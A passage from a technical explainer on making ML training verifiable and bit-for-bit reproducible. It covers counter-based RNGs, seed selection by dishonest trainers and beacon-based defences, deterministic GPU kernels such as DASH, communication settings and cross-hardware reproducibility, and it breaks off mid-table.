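Salmon and colleagues propose generators that have no such history. A counter-based generator computes the $n$th number directly:

$$x_n = b_k(n)$$

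Here $k$ is a key, which can come from the seed, and $b_k$ is a function that scrambles the counter $n$. Any worker can compute any number in the series without computing the others first.

In the toy example, suppose example $i$ gets the number $(5i + 7) \bmod 16$, where 7 is the seed. (A real generator scrambles far better.) Examples 1 to 8 get 12, 1, 6, 11, 0, 5, 10 and 15, and sorting by these numbers gives the order 5, 2, 6, 3, 7, 4, 1, 8. Step $t$ uses the examples in places $2t-1$ and $2t$ of this order. With two workers, A can prepare steps 1 and 3 while B prepares steps 2 and 4, and the batches are the same as with one worker.

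| Step | Running state, one worker | Running state, two workers | Order derived from seed and step, any number of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 6 | 3, 1 | 5, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 6, 4 | 6, 3 |
| 3 | 5, 4 | 5, 7 | 7, 4 |
| 4 | 7, 8 | 2, 8 | 1, 8 |

A job that restarts at step 3 looks up places 5 and 6 and finds examples 7 and 4. It needs only the seed and the step number, not a saved generator state. The trainer adds the epoch number to the formula to get a new order in the next epoch.

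In PyTorch, the effect of changing the number of workers depends on the type of dataset. If each example has an index, the main process draws the order and the workers only fetch the examples it requests. The data order then stays the same, but augmentation may change because the workers draw those random numbers themselves. If each worker reads its own part of a stream, the order can change too, as in the example. PyTorch's recipe for seeding the workers makes a run repeatable only if the number of workers stays the same.

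Salmon and colleagues first used counter-based generators in molecular simulations, where a program can derive random numbers from a particle's identifier instead of the processor that handles it. The results then don't depend on how many processors share the work. A training program can do the same for dropout by deriving each number from the seed, the training step, the layer and the position in the tensor. The program has to count positions across the whole minibatch, because if each of 64 GPUs counts its own examples from zero, an auditor with 8 GPUs will draw different numbers.

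Giving each thread its own key is often more convenient. Teaching slides from Florida State University generally recommend this because the streams can't overlap and nobody has to manage ranges of the counter. But they recommend dividing up the counter when results must repeat with a different number of threads, as they must for an auditor. Running out of numbers is not a concern with either method, because the generators that Salmon and colleagues present offer at least $2^{64}$ separate streams, each of which runs for at least $2^{128}$ numbers before it repeats.

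### Why the same seed can give different numbers on another GPU

The random numbers that a library generates from a seed can depend on the hardware. Srivastava and colleagues found that torch.randn, a PyTorch function that samples from a bell curve, gave different results for long inputs on different GPU types, even with the same seed. Their GPT-2 code used this function for dropout, so they wrote their own version of dropout.

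They measured the effect with torch.randint, a related function that draws random integers. With the same seed, five GPU types produced identical lists of up to 40,960 numbers. At 40,961 numbers, the T40, an older GPU, produced a different list. At 69,633, the RTX 2080 Ti's list also differed from the rest. A dropout layer in their GPT-2 test needed almost ten times as many numbers as the lower of these thresholds. They fixed the problem by generating the numbers in pieces of 40,960 or fewer and joining the pieces. They stress that the trainer and auditor must both make this change beforehand, or use an outside source of random numbers.

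The likely cause is that PyTorch assigns streams of random numbers to GPU threads. On Nvidia GPUs, it generates these numbers with Philox, one of the counter-based generators from Salmon and colleagues. The RTX 2080 Ti has 68 multiprocessors that can each hold 1,024 threads, for a total of 69,632, which is exactly the threshold in the measurements. To produce one more number, a thread has to draw twice, whereas a larger GPU can start another thread. A counter-based generator therefore does not guarantee repeatability by itself, because an implementation can still make the counter depend on the hardware.

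Users have run into similar problems. In *Reproducibility Issue of torch.tensor.exponential_()*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user reports that the last value of a random sample was 1304.79 on an RTX 3090 and 1229.90 on an A5000, though the results were repeatable on each machine. Another thread, *Even with the same seed, different random numbers are generated*, shows that with seed 10 the first number from torch.randn is −0.6014 on a CPU and −0.1029 on a GPU. The numbers in each pair are unrelated, not just rounded differently, so an auditor's run on different hardware would use different dropout masks or starting weights.

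PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases, across platforms, or between CPU and GPU. A transcript that relies on PyTorch's random number generator must therefore record the software version and the type of device that drew each set of numbers. Arun and colleagues use the generators built into PyTorch and CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for GPUs, in a library meant to produce the same bits on different hardware. Anyone who does this should check before training starts that long random tensors match across the GPU types in use.

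A more durable solution is to include the generator's code in the transcript and derive each random number from its position in the run. Counter-based generators such as Philox use integer arithmetic, which has no rounding. But converting the integers into normally distributed initial weights does involve rounding, so the trainer should still publish a hash of those weights.

### An honest run with a chosen seed

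A complete record lets an auditor replay the run, but it does not show that the trainer made the random choices without knowing how they would turn out. A trainer can train with many seeds, compare the finished models, and submit the transcript of the one they like best. Every step in that transcript is correct, and an auditor cannot distinguish it from the transcript of a trainer who got the same model by training only once.

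Suppose a property that the trainer wants turns up by chance in a fraction $p$ of runs. With $k$ independent seeds, the chance of getting it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each run has a 0.1% chance of producing the property, a thousand runs have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. Training a thousand times is prohibitively expensive for the largest models but cheap for small models and many fine-tuning jobs.

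In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) argue that a cryptographic proof that the trainer followed the training algorithm means less when the trainer also chose the random seed, which is one of the algorithm's inputs. Most such proofs let the trainer do this. Ordinary training assumes that the trainer draws random numbers honestly, but people ask for a proof because they do not trust the trainer.

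They tested how much the choice of seed can change the predictions of logistic regression, a simple method that sorts cases into two classes. For each of five datasets, they trained a reference model and then 1,000 more that differed only in the seed. They counted a prediction as confident if the reference model's probability was below 0.45 or above 0.55. Depending on the dataset, between 1.5% and 13.5% of the confident predictions flipped under at least one of the other seeds, as did 43 to 49% of the less confident ones.

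The 13.5% figure means that a trainer who wanted to change the outcome for one particular person would find a suitable seed in up to 13.5% of cases, not that one seed flips that share of the predictions at once. The confidence threshold of 0.55 is also low. However, logistic regression should be hard to bias in this way, because its loss surface has no separate minima for different seeds to end up in. Neural networks do have separate minima, and the small image classifiers that Summers and Dinneen trained disagreed on more than a tenth of the test images between any two runs.

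The data order gives a trainer much more freedom than numerical noise does. Srivastava and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in data order with pairs that differed only through GPU noise. The average distance between the weights was 133.2 for data order and 1.1 for noise. They argue from this that if the client would accept any random data order, a trainer who can only tamper with rounding has little room to cheat. But a client who accepts any order the trainer picks lets the trainer control the choice that changes the weights far more.

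A researcher who tries ten seeds and publishes the best score is also selecting a seed, often without thinking of it as cheating. An auditor who replays the published run will confirm the score but cannot know about the other nine runs.

### Taking the choice away from the trainer

If only the client needs convincing, the client can make the random choices. In the scheme by Arun and colleagues, the client specifies the initial weights, the training data and the training settings, and a trainer who departs from them loses the dispute. The client can also specify the seed. This does not convince outsiders, who may suspect the client too. Tan and colleagues point out that if several auditors each want to choose the seed, the trainer would have to repeat the training for each one.

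A public randomness beacon can serve everyone at once. A beacon is a service that publishes fresh random values at fixed times, such as the one that the US standards institute NIST set up. The order of events matters:

1. The trainer settles the dataset, code, settings and number of steps, and the rule that turns a seed into random choices. The trainer also names a future round of the beacon.
2. The trainer publishes a commitment $C$ to all of this, in a place where others can confirm the date.
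3. When the beacon publishes its value $v$ for that round, the seed becomes $s = H(C \,\|\, v)$, where $H$ is a cryptographic hash function and the bars mean joining two values end to end.
4. The trainer derives separate keys from $s$ for the initial weights, the data order, dropout and so on, and starts training.
5. The auditor later opens the commitment, computes $s$ again, and checks that the initial weights and data order follow from it.

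If the beacon value came out before the commitment, the trainer could change one comma in the dataset to get a new seed, and repeat until they got a good one. If the commitment didn't name the round, the trainer could wait for a value they liked. The hash in step 3 has to be cryptographic. Salmon and Moraes warn in *Random123*, the software library that contains Philox, that its generators are not suitable for cryptography or security. Those generators can expand a seed into dropout masks but should not produce the seed itself.

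Using a beacon requires everyone to trust its operator and depend on the service staying available. A trainer and an auditor who would rather not do so can generate the seed together with a coin-tossing protocol. The trainer picks a random number $a$ and commits to it. The auditor then replies with a random number $b$, the trainer reveals $a$, and both compute the seed from $a$ and $b$. As long as one of them picked at random, the seed is random. The trainer learns $b$ before revealing $a$ and could refuse to continue, so the rules should set a deadline for revealing $a$ that is too short to train in, and treat a missed deadline as a failed audit.

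A verifiable random function is a third way to produce the seed. The holder of its secret key can compute exactly one valid output for each input, along with a proof that anyone can check against a public key. An auditor who holds the key can use the trainer's commitment as the input and return the output as the seed. The auditor cannot choose the output, and the seed can stay private until somebody needs to check it. If the trainer held the key, they could compute the outputs for many slightly different datasets and commit to the one whose output they prefer. To prevent this, the input would have to include something the trainer doesn't control, such as a beacon value.

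A scheme by Choi and colleagues uses no outside source and derives the seed from the data:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, H(d_a) \,\|\, s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the training examples and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses. The seed fixes the initial weights and the data order. Changing a single bit of one example changes the order completely. This makes it very hard for the trainer to invent a second dataset that would lead to weights it already has, because it cannot know what the weights will be when training reaches a fake example.

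The scheme is not designed to stop a trainer from choosing among genuine runs. Choi and colleagues include $s_{\text{rand}}$ so that trainers can experiment with different seeds, and its 32 bits allow about 4.3 billion of them. Removing $s_{\text{rand}}$ would not prevent this choice, since a harmless edit to the data also changes the seed. Hashing a commitment to the data has a similar weakness, according to Tan and colleagues. A commitment that hides its contents usually includes random padding, and the trainer can try different padding until they get a seed they like. Using a beacon value released after the commitment prevents all these ways of choosing a seed. Tan and colleagues avoid the seed altogether by proving that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one, but this works only for certain kinds of model.

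An auditor also has to check that the trainer used the prescribed order. A full replay checks this directly. The statistical test by Choi and colleagues takes less compute, but it can detect only whether an example was used between two particular checkpoints. It therefore needs at least two checkpoints per epoch, because with only one, every example would fall in the same interval whatever the order.

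### What a public seed leaves open

A beacon gives one seed per commitment, but a trainer can make many commitments. A trainer who registers ten runs, finishes them all and shows only one has chosen among ten seeds. A public register helps if its rules require a result for every entry, including failed runs. A trainer could still evade this rule by registering under several names.

Some runs fail even when the trainer is honest. When the loss suddenly shoots up, engineers may go back to an earlier checkpoint and skip a few batches. Each time, the trainer gets to make another choice after the seed is known. The trainer should therefore commit in advance to what will count as a failure and how the run will continue, for example by skipping the next hundred batches. An auditor can then treat any other departure from the declared order as a violation.

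The seed also doesn't constrain the settings. A trainer can run trials before the commitment and pick a learning rate, data mixture or stopping point that favours the desired result under most seeds. The later beacon value stops the trainer from picking a lucky seed, but it doesn't prevent this bias. Choi and colleagues note that a trainer could also secretly use a lower learning rate than reported for a while, to disguise suspiciously large changes in the weights. Replaying the affected steps would expose the false setting, but checking the seed would not.

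Training on data that arrives during the run is harder still. When the data comes in large portions, Choi and colleagues derive a new seed from each portion, which works as long as there are too many possible orders to try them all. They say their protocol does not cover reinforcement learning or other online training, because nobody knows the data in advance. A beacon can still fix the random numbers a model uses to sample its answers, since those do not depend on the data, but it cannot fix what a web search returns or how a human rater scores an answer. The trainer has to record these search results and scores, and the auditor needs other evidence that the record is true.

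## Making a run repeat bit for bit on the same hardware

Once the trainer has recorded every random choice, only numerical noise can make an honest rerun differ. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to its Primus training software, treats a seeded run and a bitwise-deterministic run as separate goals. Seeding adds little overhead. Bitwise determinism also requires kernels that avoid atomic additions, and it slows training. Engineers can achieve it on current GPUs if the rerun uses the same chips, software and number of GPUs. They should make the changes in a fixed order, because a later library update can replace a carefully chosen kernel.

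### Fix the software and the chip

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, which Nvidia chips usually run through a library called cuBLAS. The library's manual, *CUBLAS Library*, guarantees the same bits on every run only with the same version of Nvidia's CUDA toolkit, on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of streaming multiprocessors (the units that execute a GPU's threads). Some H100 cards have 114 multiprocessors and others have 132, so the transcript should record the exact card, not just the name of the chip.

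A container, which packages a program with all its libraries, fixes most of the software. The transcript should identify the container by a hash of its contents, since a label such as "latest" may refer to different software a week later. The GPU driver runs outside the container, on the host machine, so the trainer has to record its version separately.

The cuBLAS guarantee doesn't hold when a program sends work to the GPU in several queues, called streams, that run at the same time, as ordinary training programs often do. cuBLAS may then pick a different implementation from one run to the next, depending on how it allots scratch memory. Setting the environment variable CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG to ":4096:8" prevents this and uses about 24 MiB of GPU memory. Setting it to ":16:8" also works and uses less memory, but may be slower.

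### Turn on the deterministic mode

PyTorch's single command for deterministic training, *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms*, switches about two dozen operations, including convolutions, to versions that repeat, according to its manual page. About as many others have no such version and stop the program with an error. These include cumulative sums of floating-point numbers on a GPU and the backward pass of bilinear interpolation, which resizes images. The program also stops if it needs the cuBLAS variable *CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG* and it is not set.

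These errors are useful because they name the operation, but the warn_only option turns them into warnings and lets training continue. PyTorch offers three fused versions of attention, which do the whole calculation in one kernel. With warn_only on, all three keep their non-deterministic backward pass. In strict mode, two of them switch to a deterministic backward pass, and PyTorch disables the third, which comes from cuDNN.

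A run can therefore have its deterministic setting on and still vary. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* describes such a setting in TAO, a toolkit for training vision models. TAO uses warn_only so that existing jobs keep working, and avoids the attention problem by forcing PyTorch to use its plain, unfused version. But several TAO models use bilinear interpolation, whose backward pass may give different bits each time, and for these TAO logs a warning and continues training.

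The manuals are not fully reliable either. PyTorch's manual lists the forward pass of cuDNN attention as deterministic, but Lu and colleagues traced their varying results on a GH200 to that kernel, even in deterministic mode. According to the current manual, strict mode should have disabled the kernel, so it may have run because of an older version of PyTorch or the warn_only option. It is safer to exclude cuDNN attention explicitly by giving PyTorch a list of the attention implementations it may use. The manual also contradicts itself about index_add, which adds values into selected rows of a tensor. One page gives it as an example of an operation that stops with an error in deterministic mode, while another lists it among the operations with a deterministic version.

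The command covers only PyTorch's own operations. Separately installed kernels have their own switches, such as FLASH_ATTENTION_DETERMINISTIC for the FlashAttention package and NVTE_ALLOW_NONDETERMINISTIC_ALGO for Nvidia's Transformer Engine. PyTorch also does not detect every case where several threads write different values to the same memory location.

JAX, Google's training library, compiles programs with XLA. The XLA flag `xla_gpu_exclude_nondeterministic_ops` restricts the compiler to deterministic kernels, and compilation fails if an operation has none. JAX users therefore learn of the problem before training starts, rather than when the program reaches the operation, as in PyTorch.

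### Stop choosing kernels by speed

In PyTorch, cuDNN can time several kernels when a convolution runs with a new set of sizes, then use the fastest for those sizes for the rest of the process. Another process may pick a different kernel, even on the same machine. Setting torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark to False makes the choice repeatable. The chosen kernel may still produce different results from run to run, so a job with convolutions needs the deterministic setting too.

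When XLA compiles a program, it times different kernels for matrix multiplications and convolutions and picks the fastest. The times can differ by microseconds, so a hot GPU or a busy operating system can change which kernel it picks. A user can switch the tests off, but may end up with slow kernels. For a long run, it is better to test once, save the choices in a file, and make the compiler reuse them. An auditor will need that file, so it should be included in the transcript.

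It is best to set explicitly whether XLA runs live timing tests, because the relevant flags are easy to confuse. Sergachev proposed the newer flag in the 2024 code change *Add new flag xla_gpu_exclude_nondeterministic_ops* to let users exclude non-deterministic kernels and still run timing tests on the rest. An older, broader flag, xla_gpu_deterministic_ops, did not allow this. However, OpenXLA's current documentation lists disabling live timing tests among the effects of the newer flag too.

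### Give every sum one order

Any remaining atomic additions must be replaced by a kernel that adds in a fixed order. For a word that occurs forty times in a minibatch, a deterministic kernel can sort the contributions to the word's gradient by position, then have one thread add all forty in that order. The sorting can reduce throughput substantially, according to OpenXLA. NVIDIA's CUB library also offers ready-made reductions with a choice of determinism guarantees. The strictest, which gives identical results across different GPUs, takes 20 to 30% longer for large sums on an H200.

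Most of a language model needs no such change. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a matrix multiplication can vary only if the kernel splits the sum for a single output among several thread blocks (groups of threads that run together on one multiprocessor). Large training batches have enough outputs to keep the GPU busy without splitting sums. Normalization and the forward pass of attention usually keep each sum inside one block. The backward pass of attention is harder to make deterministic, and it accounts for most of the slowdown that determinism causes.

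### Why the attention backward pass is hard

Attention gives every position in a text three vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares each query with the keys to decide how much of each value to use. The backward pass has to compute gradients for all three. To do this on many multiprocessors at once, the widely used FlashAttention kernels cut the queries, keys and values into blocks. If $G_{ji}$ is the gradient of the comparison scores between query block $j$ and key block $i$, then, leaving out a constant factor,

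$$dQ_j = \sum_i G_{ji} K_i \qquad\qquad dK_i = \sum_j G_{ji}^{\top} Q_j$$

Each thread block takes one key block and goes through the queries. It can compute all of $dK_i$ and the matching value gradient by itself, keeping the running totals in its fastest memory. But $dQ_j$ is a sum over all key blocks, so every thread block has to add its part to the same place in memory.

By default, attention kernels sum gradients in the backward pass with atomic additions, whose order can change from run to run. Qiang and colleagues repeated the same backward pass ten times and found that the largest deviation in the gradient averaged 0.00024 when every position could attend to every other. It averaged 0.00049 with a causal mask, which most language models use and which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. When the order of addition was fixed, the deviation was zero in both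 cases.

FlashAttention-3 makes the thread blocks take turns so that they add their results in a fixed order. Block 0 adds its part of $dQ_j$, then block 1, and so on. This cuts the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9%, mostly because blocks have to wait. With a causal mask, only the last query block attends to the last key block, so the multiprocessor with that key block has a single piece of work. It finishes quickly but has to wait to add its result, because the multiprocessor with the first key block must work through all the earlier query blocks before it reaches the last one.

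### How DASH reduces the waiting

DASH keeps the order of addition fixed but changes the order in which the multiprocessors do their work. Qiang and colleagues model the work as a graph whose longest path determines when the job ends. Each piece of work has a computation that takes time $c$ and an addition that takes time $r$, and arrows show which additions must come before others. Qiang and colleagues prove that these ordering rules add no delay as long as no arrow leads from a later stage of one multiprocessor's work to an earlier stage of another's. In practice, two multiprocessors should never be ready to add to the same query gradient at the same time.

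Without a causal mask, starting each multiprocessor on a different query block is enough. With four multiprocessors, P0 to P3, the schedule looks like this:

| Time slot | P0 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $dQ_0$ | $dQ_1$ | $dQ_2$ | $dQ_3$ |
| 2 | $dQ_1$ | $dQ_2$ | $dQ_3$ | $dQ_0$ |
| 3 | $dQ_2$ | $dQ_3$ | $dQ_0$ | $dQ_1$ |
| 4 | $dQ_3$ | $dQ_0$ | $dQ_1$ | $dQ_2$ |

Contributions to $dQ_0$ always arrive from P0, P3, P2 and P1, in that order, and nobody waits.

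With a causal mask, the simpler of two methods is to go through the query blocks backwards. All the multiprocessors have work for the last query block, so they start there. Those with little work finish early and move on to the next attention head (a model runs many copies of attention, called heads, side by side). For $n$ multiprocessors and an even number $m$ of heads, the estimated times are

$$T_{\text{FlashAttention-3}} \approx m\,n\,(c+r) + (n-1)\,r$$

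$$T_{\text{backwards}} \approx \frac{m\,(n+1)(c+r)}{2} + (n-1)\,r$$

With four multiprocessors, eight heads, $c=3$ and $r=1$, the time falls from 131 units to 83. The other method pairs the key block that has the most work with the one that has the least, the second most with the second least, and so on. This removes the final term and reduces the time to 80 units.

The gains on real chips are smaller. On Nvidia's H800, DASH ran the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast as FlashAttention-3. The graph leaves out the delay of signals between multiprocessors, which ranges from about 200 to more than 500 clock cycles. This delay made DASH slightly slower than FlashAttention-3 at the longest sequence tested without a mask, 16,384 tokens. The pairing method is the fastest in theory, but it was slower than the backwards order when each head used vectors of 128 numbers. It needs about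 ten more registers per thread, which is more than the chip has, so some data had to be kept in slower memory.

A kernel that loses 37.9% of its throughput takes about 61% longer. Even if DASH's largest gain applied where that loss occurs, the deterministic kernel would still take about a quarter longer than the non-deterministic one. The effect on training is much smaller, since attention is only part of the work. Over the forward and backward passes of a whole transformer block, DASH saved about 5% on average compared with deterministic FlashAttention-3.

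DASH and FlashAttention-3 each give identical results on every run, but they add numbers in different orders, so their results can differ from each other in the last bits. An auditor therefore has to use the same kernel version and schedule as the trainer. Switching to a faster deterministic kernel released partway through a run is a software change like any other.

### Fix the layout and the communication

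As AMD advises, a rerun should use the same number of GPUs and divide the model among them in the same way. It should also add up their gradients by the same method.

The best measurement of the total overhead comes from *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang for cryptographic proofs of training. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on one machine with eight H100s, using fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores a slice of the weights and fetches the others when it needs them. They chose deterministic settings for each component instead of using PyTorch's general command. These settings were FlashAttention-2's deterministic backward pass, fixed cuBLAS algorithms, and NVLS, which adds gradients inside the switch between the GPUs.

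| Sequence length (tokens) | Ordinary step (ms) | Deterministic step (ms) | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 | 540.3 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 | 1,038.0 | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 | 1,222.0 | 8.2% |

Matrix multiplication accounted for about 0.8% and communication for almost nothing. The rest came mainly from attention, which is why the overhead rises with sequence length. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues apply the same percentages to a 405-billion-parameter model, but the measurement did not include a model of that size or training across many machines.

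Larger models usually also need tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's matrices across several GPUs that then add up their partial results. Within one machine, NVLS stopped giving repeatable results for these sums when messages exceeded 128 MB. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found only two settings that made the sums repeatable. Adding in a tree loses 64% of the bandwidth, and passing a total around a ring with a single thread block loses 89%, which they consider unusable. Sums between two machines were repeatable with the default settings at every size they tried, from 32 to 1,024 MB.

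It is less clear how much the lost bandwidth slows training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the tree could add 6 to 10% to a step, but argue that the real slowdown is probably small because GPUs can communicate and compute at the same time. Their example, a 100 MB message that takes about 0.6 milliseconds, is below the 128 MB limit and so might not need the slow setting at all. In the 405-billion-parameter Llama, which has 16,384 two-byte values per token, a message passes the limit at around 4,000 tokens. Overlapping communication with computation may not be possible either. According to NVIDIA's *bridge.recipes.utils.determinism_utils*, the documentation for part of a library for training large models, the deterministic configuration turns off this overlap for tensor-parallel communication because the overlap relies on operations that do not repeat. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues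 propose a custom kernel with a fixed order of addition for eight GPUs, but have not yet tested it in training.

NVIDIA prescribes the ring algorithm for bit-exact runs, but *Fix batch invariant mode* (wwwjn, 2026), a change to PyTorch's torchtitan library, replaced the ring with a tree because the ring was not deterministic. The finding that a ring repeats only with a single thread block may explain this, since choosing the ring fixes the path of the running total but perhaps not how the communication library divides a large message among thread blocks. It is therefore safer for engineers to test the setting on their own machines with messages as large as those in the real run, because a small trial model may stay below the size at which the fault appears.

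### Save everything a restart needs

Long runs stop and restart, and a checkpoint that lets training continue may not contain enough to repeat the run exactly. Besides the weights, optimizer state and random generator states, the checkpoint must include the position in the data, the step number used by the learning-rate schedule, and any scaling factors that low-precision training adjusts as it goes. It must also store every value at the precision used in training. If training holds a 32-bit copy of the weights and the checkpoint stores only 16 bits, the restarted run begins from different weights.

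The restart also has to use the same kernels, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include the order of reductions and the precision settings in the records needed for a replay. To test a checkpoint, an engineer can train for twenty steps without stopping, then start again from the same initial state, train for ten steps, save, close the program, reload, and train for ten more. The two final states should have the same hash.

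### Run twice and compare

To test all these settings together, the engineer runs a short job twice from start to finish, launching the program afresh each time, and compares hashes of the weights and optimizer state after each step. The job should use the real model's layer sizes, longest sequences and number of GPUs, and should run long enough to include a checkpoint and restart. If an auditor will have to repeat the training on other machines of the same type, the second run should also use other machines of that type.

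| What the engineer sees | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The program stops and names an operation | No deterministic version, or no cuBLAS setting | Replace the operation or set the variable |
| A warning appears and training continues | The warn_only option | Turn on strict mode |
| XLA stops with a "NotFound" error | The file of saved kernel choices is incomplete | Repeat the timing tests and save all choices |
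| A step repeats within one process but not in a new one | Choice of kernels by timing | Turn timing off or reuse saved choices |
| One GPU gives different gradients for the same step within one process | Atomic additions | Find and replace the kernel |
| Each GPU's gradients match but their sum does not | Communication algorithm or overlap | Change the algorithm, turn overlap off |
| Runs match until a restart and differ at the next step | Missing or rounded state in the checkpoint | Complete the checkpoint |
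| New runs match each other but not an old record | Changed driver, library or card | Restore the original |
| A mismatch occurs once, or only on one GPU | Faulty hardware or a rare timing fault | Repeat the step on another GPU |

Few published runs come with this kind of evidence. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, cites a method by Chen and colleagues that records random choices, replays them, and patches the operations that still vary. The method exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model. OPEN-1B, whose training steps can be recomputed, is a larger example. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, make the largest claim. They describe deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, and report that DASH's 5% gain matches their internal experience on thousands of GPUs. This suggests deterministic training is practical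 at that scale, but their report is about speed and doesn't show two large runs with matching hashes.

### Mixture-of-experts models, changing clusters and faulty chips

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts, instead of through the whole network. The model chooses experts using scores it computes, so the choice repeats if the scores do. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the exchange of tokens between GPUs also repeated at every size they tested. But these models have more places where non-determinism can enter. The number of tokens each expert receives changes from step to step, so a library that selects kernels by timing them has to keep making new selections for new matrix sizes. The program also has to add the outputs of several experts for the same token, and a fast kernel may do this with atomic additions.

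Small errors also have larger effects, because a difference in the last bit can send a token to a different expert when two experts have nearly equal scores. Two runs will then differ greatly on a few tokens and still agree almost exactly on the others. The place to look is just before the choice of expert, where the scores will differ slightly.

Elastic clusters add or remove GPUs during a run, which changes how the gradient sum is divided. The simplest solution is to record every change so that the auditor can replay each stretch of the run with the original layout. The trainer could also make the sum independent of the number of GPUs. For example, the program could split every minibatch of 1,024 examples into 64 groups of 16 and always add the 64 gradients in the same tree. Each GPU would process one group if there were 64 GPUs, or two in turn if there were 32, keeping the two gradients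 separate until the tree combines them. The kernels would run on the same matrix sizes and the gradients would be added in the same order in both cases. Standard communication libraries do not work this way, so the trainer would have to write and test the code.

Deterministic settings make it easier to find a chip that computes wrong results without reporting an error, though they can't prevent those errors. A wrong sum looks like the usual variation between runs unless the run is deterministic, in which case any mismatch needs an explanation. The engineer can load the last matching checkpoint and repeat the step on several GPUs. If one GPU disagrees with all the others, it is probably faulty. An auditor should consider this kind of fault before accusing a trainer of cheating, since an honest trainer whose chip failed once will have a transcript that no working machine can reproduce.

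### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a bitwise repeatable run must reproduce the model's answers as well as the updates. Training normally uses the same batch sizes every time, but the software that generates answers groups whatever requests are waiting and removes each answer when it is finished, so its batch sizes vary. The developers of SGLang, one such program, identify this variation as the main cause of different outputs.

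Batch-invariant kernels solve this by processing each request the same way regardless of what else is in the batch. An ordinary kernel may split a long sum across many multiprocessors when there is only one request, to keep them busy, but compute each sum on a single multiprocessor when there are a hundred. A batch-invariant kernel always splits the sum into the same pieces and adds them in the same order. How much this slows the computation depends on the load. With few requests, some multiprocessors may be idle, but large batches can keep the chip busy anyway. SGLang's version builds on kernels that the company Thinking Machines Lab released.

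At least two open-source libraries document the complete setup. Slime combines SGLang's deterministic generation with the deterministic mode of Megatron, Nvidia's training library, and vime uses the generation program vLLM in place of SGLang. Both use the ring setting for communication and give a training script for a model with half a billion parameters. These scripts are useful starting points, but they don't test communication in a large model. Users of vime also have to uninstall FlashAttention-3, a faster attention kernel, so they lose its speed on top of any time lost to adding numbers in a fixed order.

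A run can repeat bit for bit and still have a mismatch between generation and training. The program that generates answers and the program that trains on them usually use different kernels, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Many training methods use the ratio of these probabilities to correct for changes in the model since it generated the answer. If the model has not changed, the ratio should be exactly 1. But if the trainer's probability is 0.1% higher for every token, the ratio for a 1,000-token answer is $1.001^{1000}$, or about 2.7. Errors in both directions would partly cancel. The torchtitan change that replaced the ring with a tree is meant to remove the mismatch by giving the trainer the same communication settings as vLLM, so that both produce identical bits.

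Even when all the arithmetic repeats exactly, differences in timing can change the run. Many reinforcement learning systems start an update as soon as enough answers have arrived, so a short delay on one machine can change which answers go into a minibatch. The logs of the two runs then show the same answers to each prompt, grouped into different minibatches. The trainer can avoid this by fixing which prompts belong to each update and waiting for all their answers, which leaves some GPUs idle. Alternatively, the trainer can record the order in which answers arrived, and the auditor can reuse that order.

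## Getting the same bits on different hardware

The deterministic settings make a run repeatable only on the type of chip that produced it. An auditor can sometimes rent the same type, but cloud providers retire old chips, and a regulator or a rival state may be unable to buy new ones.

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, with 23 million weights, from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned the 117-million-weight GPT-2 on Shakespeare. They ran both jobs on three Nvidia GPUs, an A40 (10,752 cores), a Titan XP (3,840) and an RTX 2080 Ti (4,352). With the same software version and seed, and the deterministic flags on, runs on the same type of GPU gave the same results, but each type produced a different model. The distance between the models' weights kept growing during training.

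Auditors whose chips differ from the trainer's need a way to remove the differences in rounding. Both parties can agree on one order of addition, the trainer can record the places where two chips might round differently, or the auditor can imitate the trainer's chip in software. A newer method picks number formats in which most sums need no rounding.

### One order of addition for every chip

RepDL, an open-source library from Microsoft, replaces the chip maker's kernels with ones that always add numbers in the same order. As far as Arun and colleagues know, it was the first open-source library to do so. They adopted the approach in their own library, RepOps, and extended it to modern language models.

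A fixed order still leaves plenty of work to do in parallel. When a GPU multiplies matrix A by matrix B, each entry of the result C is a separate sum:

```
for each row i of A:             # any order, or all at once
    for each column j of B:      # any order, or all at once
        sum = 0
        for k = 1 to K:          # always in this order
            sum = sum + A[i][k] * B[k][j]
        C[i][j] = sum
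```

No entry of C depends on another, so the chip can compute any number of them at once. Only the inner loop has to run serially. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices gives nearly 17 million separate sums, which is enough to keep any GPU busy. Two 256 by 256 matrices give only 65,536 sums, but an RTX 3090 can hold almost 126,000 threads. An ordinary kernel can split the sums to use the idle threads, but RepOps leaves them idle.

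The benchmarks that Arun and colleagues published in February 2025 fit this. RepOps took about 200% longer than PyTorch for the 256-wide matrices. For large ones the extra time settled at 60 to 70% on an RTX 3090 and about 35% on a T4, an older and smaller GPU. Whole models varied more:

| Model | Task | Extra time on a T4 (16 GB) | Extra time on an A100 (40 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | Inference | 74% | 84% |
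| DistilBERT | Training | 258% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | Inference | 218% | 58% |
| Llama-1B | Training | 374% | 67% |

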